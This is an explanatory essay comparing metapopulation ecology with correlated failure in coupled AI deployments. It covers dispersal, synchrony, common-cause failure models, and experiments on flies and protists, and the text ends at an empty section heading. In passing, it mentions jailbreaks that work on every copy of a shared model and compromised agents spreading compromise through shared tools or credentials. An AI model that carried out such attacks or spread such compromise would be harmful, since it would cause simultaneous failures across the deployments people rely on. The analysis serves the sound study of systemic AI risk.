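# Dispersal, synchrony and correlated failure: does metapopulation theory apply to coupled AI deployments?

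## Metapopulations, coupled AI deployments and the question

A metapopulation is a set of separate populations of one species, linked by individuals that move between them. Ecologists use the idea to explain how a species can persist for a long time in a landscape where no single population does, and how it can vanish from the whole landscape at once. Movement between populations brings the species back to places where it has died out, but it can also make the populations rise and fall together, so that all of them reach a low point in the same year.

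Companies now run very large numbers of AI systems. Many are copies of the same few models, and they receive the same updates, draw on the same data and increasingly send messages to one another. They look much like a set of linked populations, but it is less clear whether the likeness is close enough for us to predict that linked AI systems will fail at the same time, or that loosening the links would help.

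### Local extinction and global extinction

The Glanville fritillary, a butterfly that lives in dry meadows on Finland's Åland Islands, forms one of the best-studied metapopulations. Each meadow is a patch, which can hold one local population. The University of Helsinki's *Glanville fritillary*, which summarizes a survey begun in the early 1990s, reports about 4,000 suitable meadows, of which the butterfly occupies 600 to 800 on average. Each year around 100 local populations die out, roughly one in seven, and butterflies settle around 100 empty meadows. If butterflies did not resettle empty meadows, losses at that rate would leave about a fifth of the populations after ten years.

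The butterfly persists through dispersal, the movement of individuals between patches. A Glanville fritillary flies only a few kilometres in its life, so butterflies are more likely to settle an empty meadow if an occupied one is nearby. Dispersal helps in two ways that ecologists often group under one name. In the rescue effect, arrivals keep a dwindling local population from going extinct. In recolonisation, they start a new population in an empty patch. Both need a source, another patch that is doing reasonably well at the time. Once every local population has died out, no source remains and the extinction is global.

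*Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate* (Kahilainen, van Nouhuys and colleagues, 2018) describes the long-term stability of a metapopulation as depending on independence between regions, so that a fall in one is offset by a rise in another. The opposite condition is synchrony, a positive correlation over time between the states of separate populations. *Spatial Synchrony in Population Dynamics* (Liebhold, Koenig and Bjørnstad, 2004) explains that if all the populations fluctuate in unison, then when one dies out the others are likely to die out too. Otherwise, some will probably be abundant enough to restock the rest.

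Dispersal causes synchrony because emigrants reduce the large populations and add to the small ones, so the sizes converge. The other main cause is shared weather, which gives populations good and bad years together even if no animals move between them. Ecologists call this the Moran effect, after the Australian statistician Patrick Moran, who described it in 1953 while working on records of Canadian lynx. He showed that if two populations follow the same simple (log-linear) rule of growth, the correlation between them should equal the correlation between the random disturbances that affect them. The hot, dry summer of 2018, which caused the Glanville fritillary's numbers to crash, is an example of such a disturbance. Liebhold and colleagues also list other species as a cause, since a predator that roams between patches can synchronize its prey populations.

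These causes produce nearly identical patterns in population counts, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the synchrony in a given case. Ecologists have worked out mathematically which conditions determine how much dispersal it takes to synchronise populations.

### What AI deployments share

A deployment is one running use of an AI system, with its own users, tools and settings. A hospital's triage assistant is a deployment, and so is a bank's customer-service agent. Few organisations that run one have built the model underneath it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a small number of models that underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Deployments that look quite separate to their users may share any of five things:

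- Weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Two deployments with the same weights will tend to handle the same input alike, mistakes included.
- Updates that a provider pushes to its customers, such as a new version of the model or a change to its standing instructions.
- Training data. Models from rival companies may have learned from much the same text, and so may have picked up the same errors from it.
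- Messages or memory. One agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers) may read another's output, call it as a tool, or consult a store of documents to which both of them write.
- Infrastructure: the cloud servers, network services and protocols without which a model cannot run or reach its tools.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the regulation of British finance, describes infrastructure as even more concentrated than the supply of models. It adds that a single firm cannot see the shared dependency from its own position.

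Coupling here means any link by which the state of one deployment can change the state of another. Messages clearly fit that definition. Identical weights may not, since one copy going wrong does not affect the others. Deciding which of the five resemble dispersal requires a separate argument.

### Failure, common cause and contagion

A failure is any occasion when a system does not do what its operator needs from it. For an AI deployment, that could be a wrong answer, an outage or a harmful action. Failures are correlated if they occur together more often than chance would produce, as when refrigerators on one street tend to stop working on the same days. A power cut that stops all of them is a common cause, because it reaches every house directly and no refrigerator affects any other. A kitchen fire that spreads from house to house is contagion.

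Correlated failure is a pattern that common cause or contagion can explain. How strong the correlation looks also depends on the time interval used to compare failures. A power cut hits every house on a street in the same second, while a fire takes an hour to travel down it. Comparing the houses minute by minute would show much less correlation in the fire than comparing them day by day.

Engineers have studied common causes for decades, above all in nuclear power, where a plant's safety depends on its backups not all failing at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to software in digital control systems, and its definition includes a "coupling mechanism" as well as a shared cause. In that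 literature, a coupling mechanism is anything that exposes several components to the same cause, such as identical code, so the term is broader than coupling as defined above.

Insurers make a similar distinction, because a single event that produces thousands of claims can ruin them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of risk: single points of failure, such as dependence on a handful of model providers; outside triggers that cause losses across independent deployments; and problems that arise when agents interact. One of its examples of an outside trigger is a court ruling that expands the liability of AI companies, which makes all the policies pay out at once even though nothing technical has failed and the deployments haven't interacted.

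*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), bases its account of risk from AI agents on the same distinction. It considers a "fleet", a population of agents that run on one underlying model. A bad update is a common shock to the whole fleet, and so is a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) if it works on every copy. Contagion occurs when a compromised agent makes others more likely to be compromised, through tools or credentials that they share.

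### Two small calculations

Suppose ten deployments each fail in 5% of trials, where a trial might be a day of operation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same trial is 0.05¹⁰, or about once in 10¹³ trials.

Now keep the 5%, but let a fifth of each deployment's failures come from a single common cause that strikes all ten. The common cause then occurs in 1% of trials, and each deployment fails for reasons of its own in about 4%. The chance that all ten fail together becomes

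0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about once in 100. The second term is too small to matter. Joint failure has become a hundred billion times more frequent, and nobody who watched a single deployment would notice a difference.

Watching the average number of failures would not help much either, because it is about half a deployment per trial in both cases. Trials with no failures become more common under the common cause, rising from 60% to 66%, because the failures cluster in fewer trials. Backups also lose most of their value. With twenty independent deployments, total failure would be rarer by another factor of 10¹³, but with the common cause it stays at once in 100 trials however many deployments are added.

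Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of failures due to the common cause, 0.2 in the example. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from an engineering software company, calls it the most basic model of its kind and says it assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. That is a strong assumption for AI, since a bad update might break the coding assistants but not the triage assistants.

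The other calculation concerns averages. Suppose that N deployments each estimate the same quantity, and someone averages their answers in the hope that the errors will cancel. Let each error have variance σ², the usual measure of how widely it scatters, and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average, add up the N variances and the N(N−1) covariances, each of which is ρσ², and divide by N². *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) goes through these steps for teams of language models that vote on an answer. The result is

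variance of the average = σ²[(1−ρ)/N + ρ].

When the errors are independent, ρ is zero and a hundred deployments cut the variance to 0.01σ². When ρ is 0.3, the same hundred cut it only to (0.007 + 0.3)σ², or 0.307σ². Adding more deployments shrinks only the 0.007, so for any positive ρ the variance can't fall below ρσ². *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states this limit formally for answers that are either right or wrong.

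*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents correlated errors by writing each model's underlying tendency to err as √ρ·U + √(1−ρ)·ξ, where U is a factor common to all the models and ξ is noise specific to each model. Averaging cancels the separate noises but leaves U, which is the same for every model, so U sets the floor.

N correlated deployments do as well as N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, a hundred deployments are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to fewer than 3.34. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states that the formula is exact even when correlations differ between pairs, as long as the errors have the same variance and ρ is the average correlation across all pairs.

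The correlation ρ is not enough to work out how often all deployments fail at once, so two studies could report the same ρ and still describe very different risks of total failure. In the example of the ten deployments with a common cause, the correlation between the failures of any two is about 0.19. Ten other deployments could have the same failure rate and the same correlation because they share a chance of failure that varies with conditions from trial to trial, without jumping to 1. If that chance follows a beta distribution (a standard choice for a quantity between 0 and 1), all ten fail together about once in 10,000 trials, a hundred times less often than under the common cause.

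### Prediction and intervention

The title question combines two questions, whether coupling predicts correlated failure and whether limiting coupling reduces it. Even if coupling predicts correlated failure, limiting it may not reduce such failure, for at least three reasons.

Coupling may only be correlated with the real cause of joint failure. Neighbouring meadows exchange the most butterflies, but they also get the same rain. Similarly, deployments that send each other messages will often run the same model from the same provider. Suppose the ten deployments above exchange messages all day, but their common cause of failure is a flaw in the weights. Coupling would then predict joint failure well, yet cutting every message link would leave its frequency at once in 100. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion in their mathematical model. Dividing a fleet into segments that cannot reach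 one another restrains contagion, but the risk from the shared model falls only if someone removes the dangerous capability or ends the shared dependence. Their logic is hard to fault, though their numbers are illustrative and the conclusion depends on the assumptions of their mathematical model.

Liebhold and colleagues report that in many population models, exchanging a few individuals each generation can synchronise two populations that grow by the same rule. If anything similar held for AI, an operator could halve the traffic between deployments and see no change in correlated failures, even though the traffic was causing them.

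Finally, the links may carry help as well as harm, just as dispersal does. The channel that delivers a bad update also delivers security fixes. Suppose that freezing all updates makes the ten deployments fully independent but, without fixes, raises each one's failure rate from 5% of trials to 10%. The chance that all ten fail together drops from one in 100 to one in ten billion, but the average number of failures per trial doubles from a half to one. A hospital that can cope with one broken triage assistant but not with ten might accept that exchange, while a shop that refunds every mistake would pay more in refunds.

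## What ecological models say about dispersal and extinction

Conservationists often protect or build corridors, strips of habitat that let animals cross from one patch to another. A corridor makes it easier for a species to return to a patch it has lost, but it may also synchronise the populations. In 2000 the ecologists David Earn, Simon Levin and Pejman Rohani worked out when dispersal can synchronise populations. Their conditions separate how a population grows from where the individuals that leave it go.

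### Ten patches that exchange individuals

Their example has ten patches. The density x in each patch runs from 0 (empty) to 1, and each generation follows from the last by a rule known as the logistic map:

x in the next generation = r·x·(1 − x).

In a nearly empty patch, 1 − x is close to 1 and the population multiplies by about r, the maximum reproductive rate. In a very crowded patch, 1 − x is small and the population crashes. At r = 4, for example, a density of 0.1 leads to 0.36, then 0.92, then 0.29.

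A single population settles at a constant density when r is between 1 and 3. Just above 3 it alternates between two densities, and as r rises further the cycle lengthens to four generations, then eight. Above about 3.57 the population is chaotic for most values of r, meaning that its densities never repeat and that two populations that start almost equal soon have unrelated densities. A small gap between two populations changes on average by a factor of e^χ per generation, where χ is the Lyapunov exponent. At r = 4 that factor is 2, so a gap of one part in a million grows as large as the populations themselves in about twenty generations. When χ is negative, the gap shrinks.

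Each new generation disperses before it breeds. Suppose that a fraction m of every population leaves and spreads evenly over the other nine patches. Consider the gap between any two patches, A and B. Patch A keeps 1 − m of its own offspring and sends m/9 of them to B, while B does the same in the other direction. Arrivals from the remaining eight patches add equally to both and so leave the gap alone. After dispersal the gap is therefore its old size times

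λ = 1 − m − m/9 = 1 − (10/9)m.

This is the second-largest, or subdominant, eigenvalue of the dispersal matrix, a table of the fraction of each population that goes to each patch. It determines how slowly differences between patches fade. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to the total population, which doesn't change when individuals move between patches. At m = 0.9, every patch keeps a tenth of its offspring and sends a tenth to each of the others, so λ is zero and all differences vanish in one generation.

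### When synchrony is possible, impossible or inevitable

Growth changes a small gap by a factor of e^χ on average, and dispersal by |λ|. Earn, Levin and Rohani's three criteria compare these effects:

- If e^χ|λ| < 1, synchrony is possible. Once the populations are close enough together, they stay together.
- If e^χ|λ| > 1, synchrony never occurs, because even the slightest difference grows.
- If r|λ| < 1, synchrony is inevitable from any starting point. Under the logistic map no gap can widen by more than a factor of r in one generation, so dispersal closes gaps faster than growth can ever open them.

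At r = 4 the first criterion becomes 2|λ| < 1. With equal exchange among ten patches, synchrony is therefore possible only if more than 45% of each population moves in every generation (m > 0.45). It becomes inevitable only above m = 0.675.

Slower growth makes synchrony easier. At r = 3, synchrony is inevitable above m = 0.6, but a population there is on the border between a constant density and a cycle, so "synchrony" mostly means that the ten patches are near the same steady level. The case r = 3.5 is more informative, since a lone population there cycles through four densities. χ is negative in this case, so any exchange makes synchrony possible, and it is inevitable above m = 0.64.

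If the same ten patches form a ring and individuals move only to the two adjacent patches, the formula becomes λ = 1 − [1 − cos(36°)]m, or about 1 − 0.19m. A difference between opposite sides of the ring fades slowly because it has to pass through all the patches in between. Whatever the value of m, |λ| stays above 0.8. At r = 4, the product e^χ|λ| therefore stays above 1.6, so no amount of movement between neighbours can synchronise the populations. At r = 3, the populations on the ring can synchronise, but no value of m guarantees it.

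The pattern of exchange matters more as patches are added. With a hundred patches and equal exchange, the threshold at r = 4 rises only from 0.45 to 0.495. On a ring of a hundred patches, λ is always at least about 0.998, so differences between patches last for hundreds of generations if growth neither widens nor narrows them.

To estimate how likely synchrony was, Earn, Levin and Rohani started the model from 10,000 random sets of densities for each pair of r and m, and counted how often all ten patches were within 10% of one another after ten generations. In much of the region where the first criterion allows synchrony, it almost never happened. The risk of synchrony was typically higher for small r and large m, and changed little when they made the patches differ slightly in quality or added moderate local noise.

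The method is useful partly because λ depends only on movement. Reproductive rates and Lyapunov exponents are hard to estimate in the field, but a conservationist with a rough map of movement can compare λ with and without a proposed corridor. If λ barely changes, the corridor is unlikely to alter the risk of synchrony much.

### From synchrony to global extinction

To connect synchrony with extinction, the three ecologists added a disturbance that had a one-in-ten chance of occurring each year and shifted the density of every patch by the same random amount. A patch lost its population if its density fell to zero or below. They ran 50,000 generations for each value of r, at four levels of dispersal from m = 0.001 to m = 0.5.

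Global extinction was much rarer than local extinction only where synchrony was improbable. When dispersal was high enough, the two were equally likely, so whenever one population died out, all of them did.

The disturbance in this model hits every patch, and dispersal increases the risk of extinction by synchronizing the patches' densities beforehand. Suppose an event lowers every density by 0.3. If all ten patches are at 0.29, the species dies out. If some are at 0.29 and others at 0.92, it survives in the denser patches and spreads back to the rest. The simulations therefore support the claim that dispersal can leave every population vulnerable to a shared shock at the same time, but not the broader claim that dispersal causes global extinction.

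In 1997, Mikko Heino and colleagues found that the rate of global extinction was closely linked to synchrony and rose with it. They modelled populations using the Ricker map, another rule that produces cycles and chaos, and exposed the populations to migration, local disturbances and global disturbances. Global disturbances synchronised the populations more strongly than migration did, while local disturbances and greater distances between patches reduced synchrony.

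Both groups also found that chaos helps species persist in these models only because chaotic populations tend to fluctuate out of sync. Populations with much simpler dynamics persist just as well if they also fluctuate out of sync. These results corrected some theorists' earlier suspicion that chaos itself helped species persist.

### Synchrony without movement

According to *The Moran effect revisited*, Patrick Moran's theorem, which underlies the Moran effect, holds exactly only if populations are isolated and have identical log-linear density dependence. The second condition means that the logarithm of next year's population is a straight-line function of the logarithm of this year's, with the same slope everywhere.

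The simplest version takes a few lines to prove. Let x and y be the logarithms of two population sizes, measured from their long-run averages, and let

x(t+1) = b·x(t) + ε(t) and y(t+1) = b·y(t) + η(t).

Here b lies between −1 and 1 and is the share of a departure from the average that remains a year later. The terms ε and η are the effects of the weather in the two places. Each has variance σ², the correlation between them is ρ, and they are independent from year to year. Each population is then a sum of past weather effects, with the effect from k years earlier weighted by bᵏ. Each population therefore has variance σ²/(1 − b²), and the covariance between them is ρσ²/(1 − b²). Dividing the covariance by the variance shows that the correlation between the populations is ρ, the same as that between the weather effects, whatever the value of b.

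The equality depends heavily on the two populations following identical rules. If one population keeps 90% of a departure from its mean into the next year (b = 0.9) and the other keeps none (b = 0), the same calculation gives a correlation of only 0.44ρ. Weather with a correlation of 0.8 would then produce populations with a correlation of about 0.35. Nonlinear growth also breaks the exact equality and can leave the populations either more or less synchronous than their environment.

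Dispersal and shared weather usually act together. Kendall, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2000), in *Dispersal, Environmental Correlation, and Spatial Synchrony in Population Dynamics*, combined them in a two-patch linear model in which a fraction D of each population moves to the other patch every generation. If dispersal alone would produce a correlation of c and shared weather alone a correlation of ρ, together they produce

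(c + ρ)/(1 + cρ).

Movement and shared weather that would each produce a correlation of 0.5 alone therefore produce 0.8 together. Separating populations reduces their correlation less when they already have more in common. With independent weather, blocking all movement would lower the correlation from 0.5 to zero. With a weather correlation of 0.5, blocking the same movement lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.5, and with a weather correlation of 0.8, it lowers the total from 0.93 to 0.8.

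Kendall and colleagues also found that populations synchronise more readily if they recover slowly. If 10% of individuals move each generation and each population has independent weather, the correlation between populations is 0.27 when half of any deviation from the steady level remains after a generation, and 0.60 when nine tenths remains. Strong local regulation returns each population to its own steady level before dispersal can bring it into step with its neighbours.

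Ecologists warn that a little dispersal or weakly correlated weather can synchronize cycling populations across a whole region. Chaotic populations resist both influences. This helps to explain why a few migrants can be enough to synchronize populations in some models, while the ten-patch model at r = 4 requires 45% dispersal.

### Steadier populations that move together

Dispersal synchronises local populations, but it also makes each one fluctuate less when individuals leave crowded patches for sparse ones. In many realistic versions of Karen Abbott's 2011 models, dispersal increased both synchrony and stability. Abbott examined the two effects together because ecologists had mostly studied them separately and many believed that synchrony prevented dispersal from stabilising populations.

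This can happen because, in Kendall and colleagues' linear model, D disappears from the equation for the sum of the two populations. A migrant leaves one patch's count and enters the other's, and it affects the total equally in either patch. Dispersal therefore can't change how much the total varies, so if it makes the populations more synchronous, each must vary less, by exactly enough to offset the added synchrony.

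Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Dispersal and metapopulation stability*, derived the same cancellation for any number of identical patches with moderate environmental noise. For two patches the relation is

variability of the total = local variability × (1 + correlation)/2,

where variability means the variance divided by the squared mean. This is the formula for the variance of an average of correlated errors, with N = 2. Suppose two isolated, uncorrelated populations each have a variability of 0.04, so that the total has 0.02. If dispersal raises their correlation to 0.6, local variability falls to 0.025, and 0.025 × 0.8 is again 0.02. Someone who saw only the rise in correlation would conclude that the metapopulation had become much riskier. In fact the total is as steady as before, and each population is less likely to die out locally.

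The balance holds approximately if the patches differ a little, but fails if they differ a lot. Wang and colleagues found that more dispersal between a fast-growing population and a slow-growing one tended to make the total population less variable. Dispersal between a large patch and a small one could make the total more variable, especially if both patches had the same good and bad years.

The cause of synchrony also matters. *Spatio-Temporal Environmental Correlation and Population Variability in Simple Metacommunities* reports model results that agree with Abbott's, associating synchrony from greater dispersal with more stable populations and synchrony from correlated environments with less stable ones. Kahilainen and colleagues give a practical reason for the difference. Migrants that synchronise populations can still recolonise empty patches, whereas shared bad weather lowers every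 population and brings no migrants to make up the loss.

The linear models describe small fluctuations around a steady level, so their results don't refute the ten-patch simulations. The logistic map at high r makes populations swing from near their maximum to near zero, and a shared shock when they are all near zero can wipe them out. Abbott and Wang are probably more relevant to species that stay near a typical abundance, and Earn, Levin and Rohani to species that boom and crash.

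### The same dispersal over short and long periods

Dispersal can increase synchrony at one timescale and decrease it at another. Luo, Reuman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of dispersal on spatial synchrony in metapopulations differ by timescale*, split the fluctuations of two linked populations into fast and slow components and measured synchrony in each.

In populations that recover gradually from a disturbance, dispersal raised synchrony in the slow fluctuations and lowered it in the fast ones. For example, two populations with a normal size of 100 might stand at 120 and 80. If a fifth of each moves to the other, the sizes become 112 and 88, so in that single step the populations change in opposite directions. Over many years, though, repeated exchange keeps their sizes close, and they drift up and down together.

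For populations that overshoot as they recover, both effects are reversed. Luo and colleagues note that gradual recovery is far more common in nature.

The researchers then measured synchrony in simulated records of different lengths. More dispersal appeared to make slowly recovering populations less synchronous in records of five generations, but it made them more synchronous in records of 60 generations from the same model. The main exception was in environments where good and bad conditions persist for many years, where dispersal raised synchrony in short records too. When the two patches were identical, dispersal still had no effect on the variability of the total population at any timescale.

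### Why intermediate dispersal can be safest

Without dispersal between patches, each local extinction is permanent, but with a great deal of it, all the patches may fail together. A small calculation shows how extinction risk can be lowest at an intermediate level of dispersal.

Take two patches. In any year each population dies out with probability p, and the two deaths have correlation ρ. The chance that both die in one year is p² + ρp(1 − p). If only one dies, the other restarts it with probability c in each later year that it survives. Let T₂ be the expected number of years to global extinction with both patches occupied, and T₁ the number with one occupied. Then

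T₂ = 1 + P(neither dies)·T₂ + P(exactly one dies)·T₁

T₁ = 1 + (1 − p)·[c·T₂ + (1 − c)·T₁].

The table solves these two equations for some invented values.

| Exchange between patches | Local risk per year (p) | Correlation (ρ) | Chance of recolonisation (c) | Expected years to global extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Moderate | 10% | 0.1 | 50% | 26.7 |
| Heavy | 10% | 0.8 | 90% | 12.1 |
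| Heavy, with fewer local extinctions | 5% | 0.8 | 90% | 24.6 |

Moderate exchange nearly doubles the species' expected lifetime, but with heavy exchange the species does worse than with none. A surviving population would almost certainly recolonise an empty patch, but the populations usually die out together, so there is seldom a survivor. Without this synchrony, the same heavy exchange would have given an expected lifetime of about 40 years.

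The last row adds the rescue effect. If it halves the local risk, heavy exchange is safer than isolation, even though the correlation is still 0.8. A high correlation alone therefore does not show that cutting the links would make a metapopulation safer, because that also depends on how many local failures the links were preventing.

Full population models can produce the same hump for other reasons. *Optimizing Metapopulation Sustainability through a Checkerboard Strategy* reports simulations of two patches under the Ricker map. In these simulations, the patches behave independently at low migration and synchronise at high migration. The populations last longest at intermediate migration, longer even than when the patches are independent, because a low point in one patch then tends to coincide with a high point in the other.

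*Minimizing the population extinction risk by migration* (2012) models a different mechanism, in which chance variation in births and deaths causes extinction, without bad weather or chaotic swings. The expected time to extinction again peaks at a small but non-zero migration rate. The most likely routes to local extinction become synchronised at very low migration rates, well before the populations mix much.

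That synchrony results from the same migration that protects the species. When patches can refill each other, the species disappears only if all of them dwindle at the same time, which is far less likely than their dwindling at different times. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (2016), a review of such calculations, describes the linked patches as lasting about as long as one patch with their combined capacity. In models of this kind, expected lifetime grows roughly exponentially with capacity. If one isolated patch would last 1,000 years, two isolated patches of the same size would last about 1,500, but a small amount of migration between them could extend that to about a million.

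More migration is worse in this model when the patches have different capacities, and synchrony has little to do with it. Very fast movement spreads individuals evenly, which overcrowds the small patches and leaves the large ones underused. Under logistic growth at equal rates, two patches that could hold 100 and 25 individuals separately would together hold only about 80. The metapopulation then behaves like a smaller single population and dies out sooner.

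In *The Interplay of Extinction and Synchrony in the Dynamics of Metapopulation Formation*, Vandermeer and Hajian-Forooshani (2021) modeled local populations that are each certain to die out when left alone. They added an Allee effect (a critical density below which a population can't recover) to the logistic map and linked 20 such populations through a common pool of migrants.

When populations were chaotic and crashed suddenly, migration rates below about 0.004 did little to prevent the metapopulation's extinction. Above that rate, some runs lasted more than 20,000 generations. In some runs above about 0.41, the metapopulation died out sooner than 20 unconnected populations would have, although other runs between 0.41 and 0.5 still lasted more than 20,000 generations.

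One run at a migration rate of 0.002 shows that synchrony alone need not cause extinction. Local populations crashed one after another. Each empty patch then received the same small share of migrants, so the populations in the crashed patches changed in perfect synchrony. At one stage, 17 of the 20 populations were synchronised in this way, kept just above zero by migrants from the three that still fluctuated independently. The whole metapopulation went extinct only after those three had also crashed, at generation 98. Vandermeer and Hajian-Forooshani conclude only that synchronisation "frequently" leads to the extinction of the metapopulation.

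How local populations died out made a large difference. When they declined gradually instead of crashing from high numbers, more migration pulled them all below the critical density at the same time, and no lasting metapopulation formed.

### Irregular landscapes and unequal patches

Most of these models place every patch at an equal distance from the others, or on a ring or grid, and assume that every dispersing individual arrives. Tao, Hastings and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape fragmentation overturns classical metapopulation thinking*, simulated individuals on irregular maps, some with only about a tenth of their area habitable. They compared "residents", species that disperse and compete over short distances, with long-distance "migrants".

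Classical models suggested that fragmentation makes populations less synchronous. Tao and colleagues found that this was typically true for residents, but that fragmentation made populations of migrants more synchronous, especially when environmental conditions were similar over long distances. Residents died out first on an unbroken landscape, but migrants died out faster on fragmented ones because many of them landed where nothing could live. The ten-patch model leaves out this direct risk of moving.

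Stronger environmental fluctuations usually hasten extinction, and they did so on the unbroken landscape, but on highly fragmented maps they delayed the extinction of long-distance migrants. The direction of the effect could change with the size of the map. In most of these comparisons, "fragmentation" removes both habitat and connections, but Tao and colleagues also ran the model with the same fragments gathered into one square block. The species often lasted much longer in that block, especially residents on large landscapes, so scattering the habitat did harm beyond the loss of area.

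*Habitat heterogeneity and dispersal network structure as drivers of metacommunity dynamics* (Bernardi, Doimo et al., 2026) derives an exact condition for a species to persist when patches have different extinction rates. The condition uses a matrix of the rates at which each patch can colonise the others, divided by the local death rates. The species persists if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1 and disappears if it is below 1. For identical patches, this reduces to the older rule that colonisation must outweigh death across the network.

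The leading eigenvalue of the colonisation matrix shows whether recolonisation can keep up with local extinctions, while Earn, Levin and Rohani's λ, the second eigenvalue of the dispersal matrix, shows how quickly patches become alike. A new corridor can help patches recover from extinctions but also make synchrony more likely.

Bernardi and colleagues find that uneven networks, in which a few hubs connect to many patches, tend to help a species survive, particularly if its dispersers explore little before settling. Their persistence condition assumes a constant death rate in each patch, which rules out bad years that affect several patches at once. It therefore includes a hub's contribution to recolonisation but omits the risk that the hub also synchronises the surrounding populations.

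## What laboratory and field studies of dispersal found

To test these models, an ecologist has to control how many individuals move, count several populations over many generations, and repeat the experiment often enough to rule out chance. That is hardly possible with butterflies or lynx, so nearly all the experiments use small invertebrates or single-celled organisms. In most of them, a researcher moves the dispersers by hand.

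Yang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersal Increases Spatial Synchrony of Populations but Has Weak Effects on Population Variability*, looked for experiments that changed dispersal directly and had at least three replicates with dispersal and at least three without. Their searches returned more than 3,000 articles, but only 24 studies qualified.

### Fruit flies at three levels of dispersal

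Dey and Joshi (2006), in *Stability via asynchrony in Drosophila metapopulations with low migration rates*, kept fruit flies in twelve metapopulations, each a ring of nine vials. They gave the larvae little food and the adults plenty, which makes fly numbers swing widely from one generation to the next. In eight of the metapopulations, they moved mated females from each vial to the two beside it once a generation. They moved 10% of the females in four of these and 30% in the other four. The remaining four metapopulations had no migration. The experiment ran for 21 generations.

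To measure instability they used a fluctuation index,

FI = (1/(T·N̄)) × Σ |N(t+1) − N(t)|,

which is the average change in numbers from one generation to the next, divided by the average population size N̄ over T generations. An index of 1 means that a population typically changes by its own average size every generation.

The total number of flies fluctuated least at 10% dispersal, even though individual vials fluctuated more at 10% than at 30%. At 10%, neighbouring vials tended to be out of phase, so a peak in one offset a trough in the next. At 30%, the vials peaked and crashed together, so the total fluctuated more.

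The fuller account in Dey's doctoral thesis (2007), *Experimental and Theoretical Investigation of the Dynamics and Stability of Single Populations and Metapopulations*, gives some reasons for caution. The three treatments clearly differed in how synchronous neighbouring vials were (p < 0.005), but the difference in how much the total population fluctuated just missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.055). The isolated vials were also a poor control. In each isolated metapopulation, an average of 3.35 of the nine populations died out every generation, and the researchers restarted each one with eight flies. About a third of the vials therefore began each generation at the same size, which probably explains why unlinked vials rose and fell together. This also makes the comparison between 10% and 30% dispersal more trustworthy than the one between 10% and no dispersal.

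Dey's simulations of the experiment largely avoid this problem, because far fewer populations died out in them. Isolated populations were uncorrelated in the simulations, and 10% dispersal still gave the steadiest total population. Low dispersal probably has a real advantage over isolation, though the evidence for this depends partly on the Ricker map.

The ecologists Ranta and Kaitala were surprised that neighbouring populations were out of phase, and suggested random variation as the cause. Dey and Joshi (2006), in *Response to comment on "Stability via asynchrony in Drosophila metapopulations"*, answered that random variation in a pair of patches could produce synchrony as easily as asynchrony. When they simulated nine patches with 10% dispersal, random growth rates and occasional local extinctions, neighbours fell out of phase in almost every run.

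Other experiments show a similar reversal between low and high dispersal. Yang and colleagues fitted a line to the pooled results. It predicts that moving 1% of individuals at a time makes the total population about 23% less variable than in the controls, and that moving 20% makes it about 37% more variable. Dispersal switches from reducing variability to increasing it near 10%, but this is not a general threshold, because the percentage is per transfer and the number of transfers per generation differs between experiments.

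### How little dispersal it takes

Fox, Legault and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear Effect of Dispersal Rate on Spatial Synchrony of Predator-Prey Cycles*, studied two single-celled organisms, *Tetrahymena* and its predator *Euplotes*. In a bottle, the prey multiply, crash as predator numbers catch up, and stay scarce for a long time before the next outbreak. The researchers started 55 pairs of bottles out of phase, with prey abundant in one bottle of each pair and scarce in the other. They moved the bottles between a warm and a cool incubator on unrelated schedules, which made synchrony harder. Every weekday they swapped a fixed share of the liquid between the two bottles in each pair. They tested eleven levels of exchange, from zero to 12.5%, with five pairs at each.

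Exchanges of 0.5% to 1%, or 0.1% to 0.4% of the prey per generation, could substantially synchronize the populations in the bottles within two or three cycles. Animals in nature move between patches at an average rate of around 15% per generation, so Fox and colleagues expect synchrony to be common wherever populations cycle in this way.

Average synchrony rose steeply at very low rates of exchange and then levelled off. On the fitted curve, the average correlation is 0.17 when 0.5% of the liquid is exchanged, 0.45 at 6.25% and 0.49 at 12.5%. Halving the highest rate would therefore have barely lowered the correlation, and reducing it to 0.2 would have required cutting that rate by about 95%.

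These are averages, and pairs given the same treatment varied widely. Even at the highest dispersal rates, some pairs showed almost perfect synchrony and others almost none. Some came into phase and later drifted out. When only a few cells remain in a bottle, a handful of chance births and deaths can determine when the next outbreak begins.

The pattern of exchange also affected synchrony, as the ring model suggests it should. Fox and Hopson (2017), in *Effect of dispersal pattern on spatial synchrony*, used the same two species in 16 metapopulations of 15 bottles each. In half of the metapopulations, dispersers went only to the nearest bottles, while in the other half each disperser had a 30% chance of going to a bottle chosen at random. The average correlation was 0.70 with nearest-bottle dispersal alone, and the random trips raised it to 0.81 by synchronising distant bottles. They didn't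 make neighbouring bottles less synchronous, because neighbours were already exchanging more dispersers than they needed to stay synchronised.

Most experiments have found weaker effects than these. Across the studies that measured synchrony, Yang and colleagues estimate that dispersal raised the correlation by 0.22 on average. The increase was 0.29 in metapopulations of two patches, but only 0.12 in larger ones, where it was not clearly different from zero. Yang and colleagues also found no detectable effect of dispersal when conditions in the patches varied, whether together or independently. Kendall and colleagues' formula predicts a small effect when conditions vary together, but it doesn't predict the result for conditions that varied independently.

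### When synchronous populations died out

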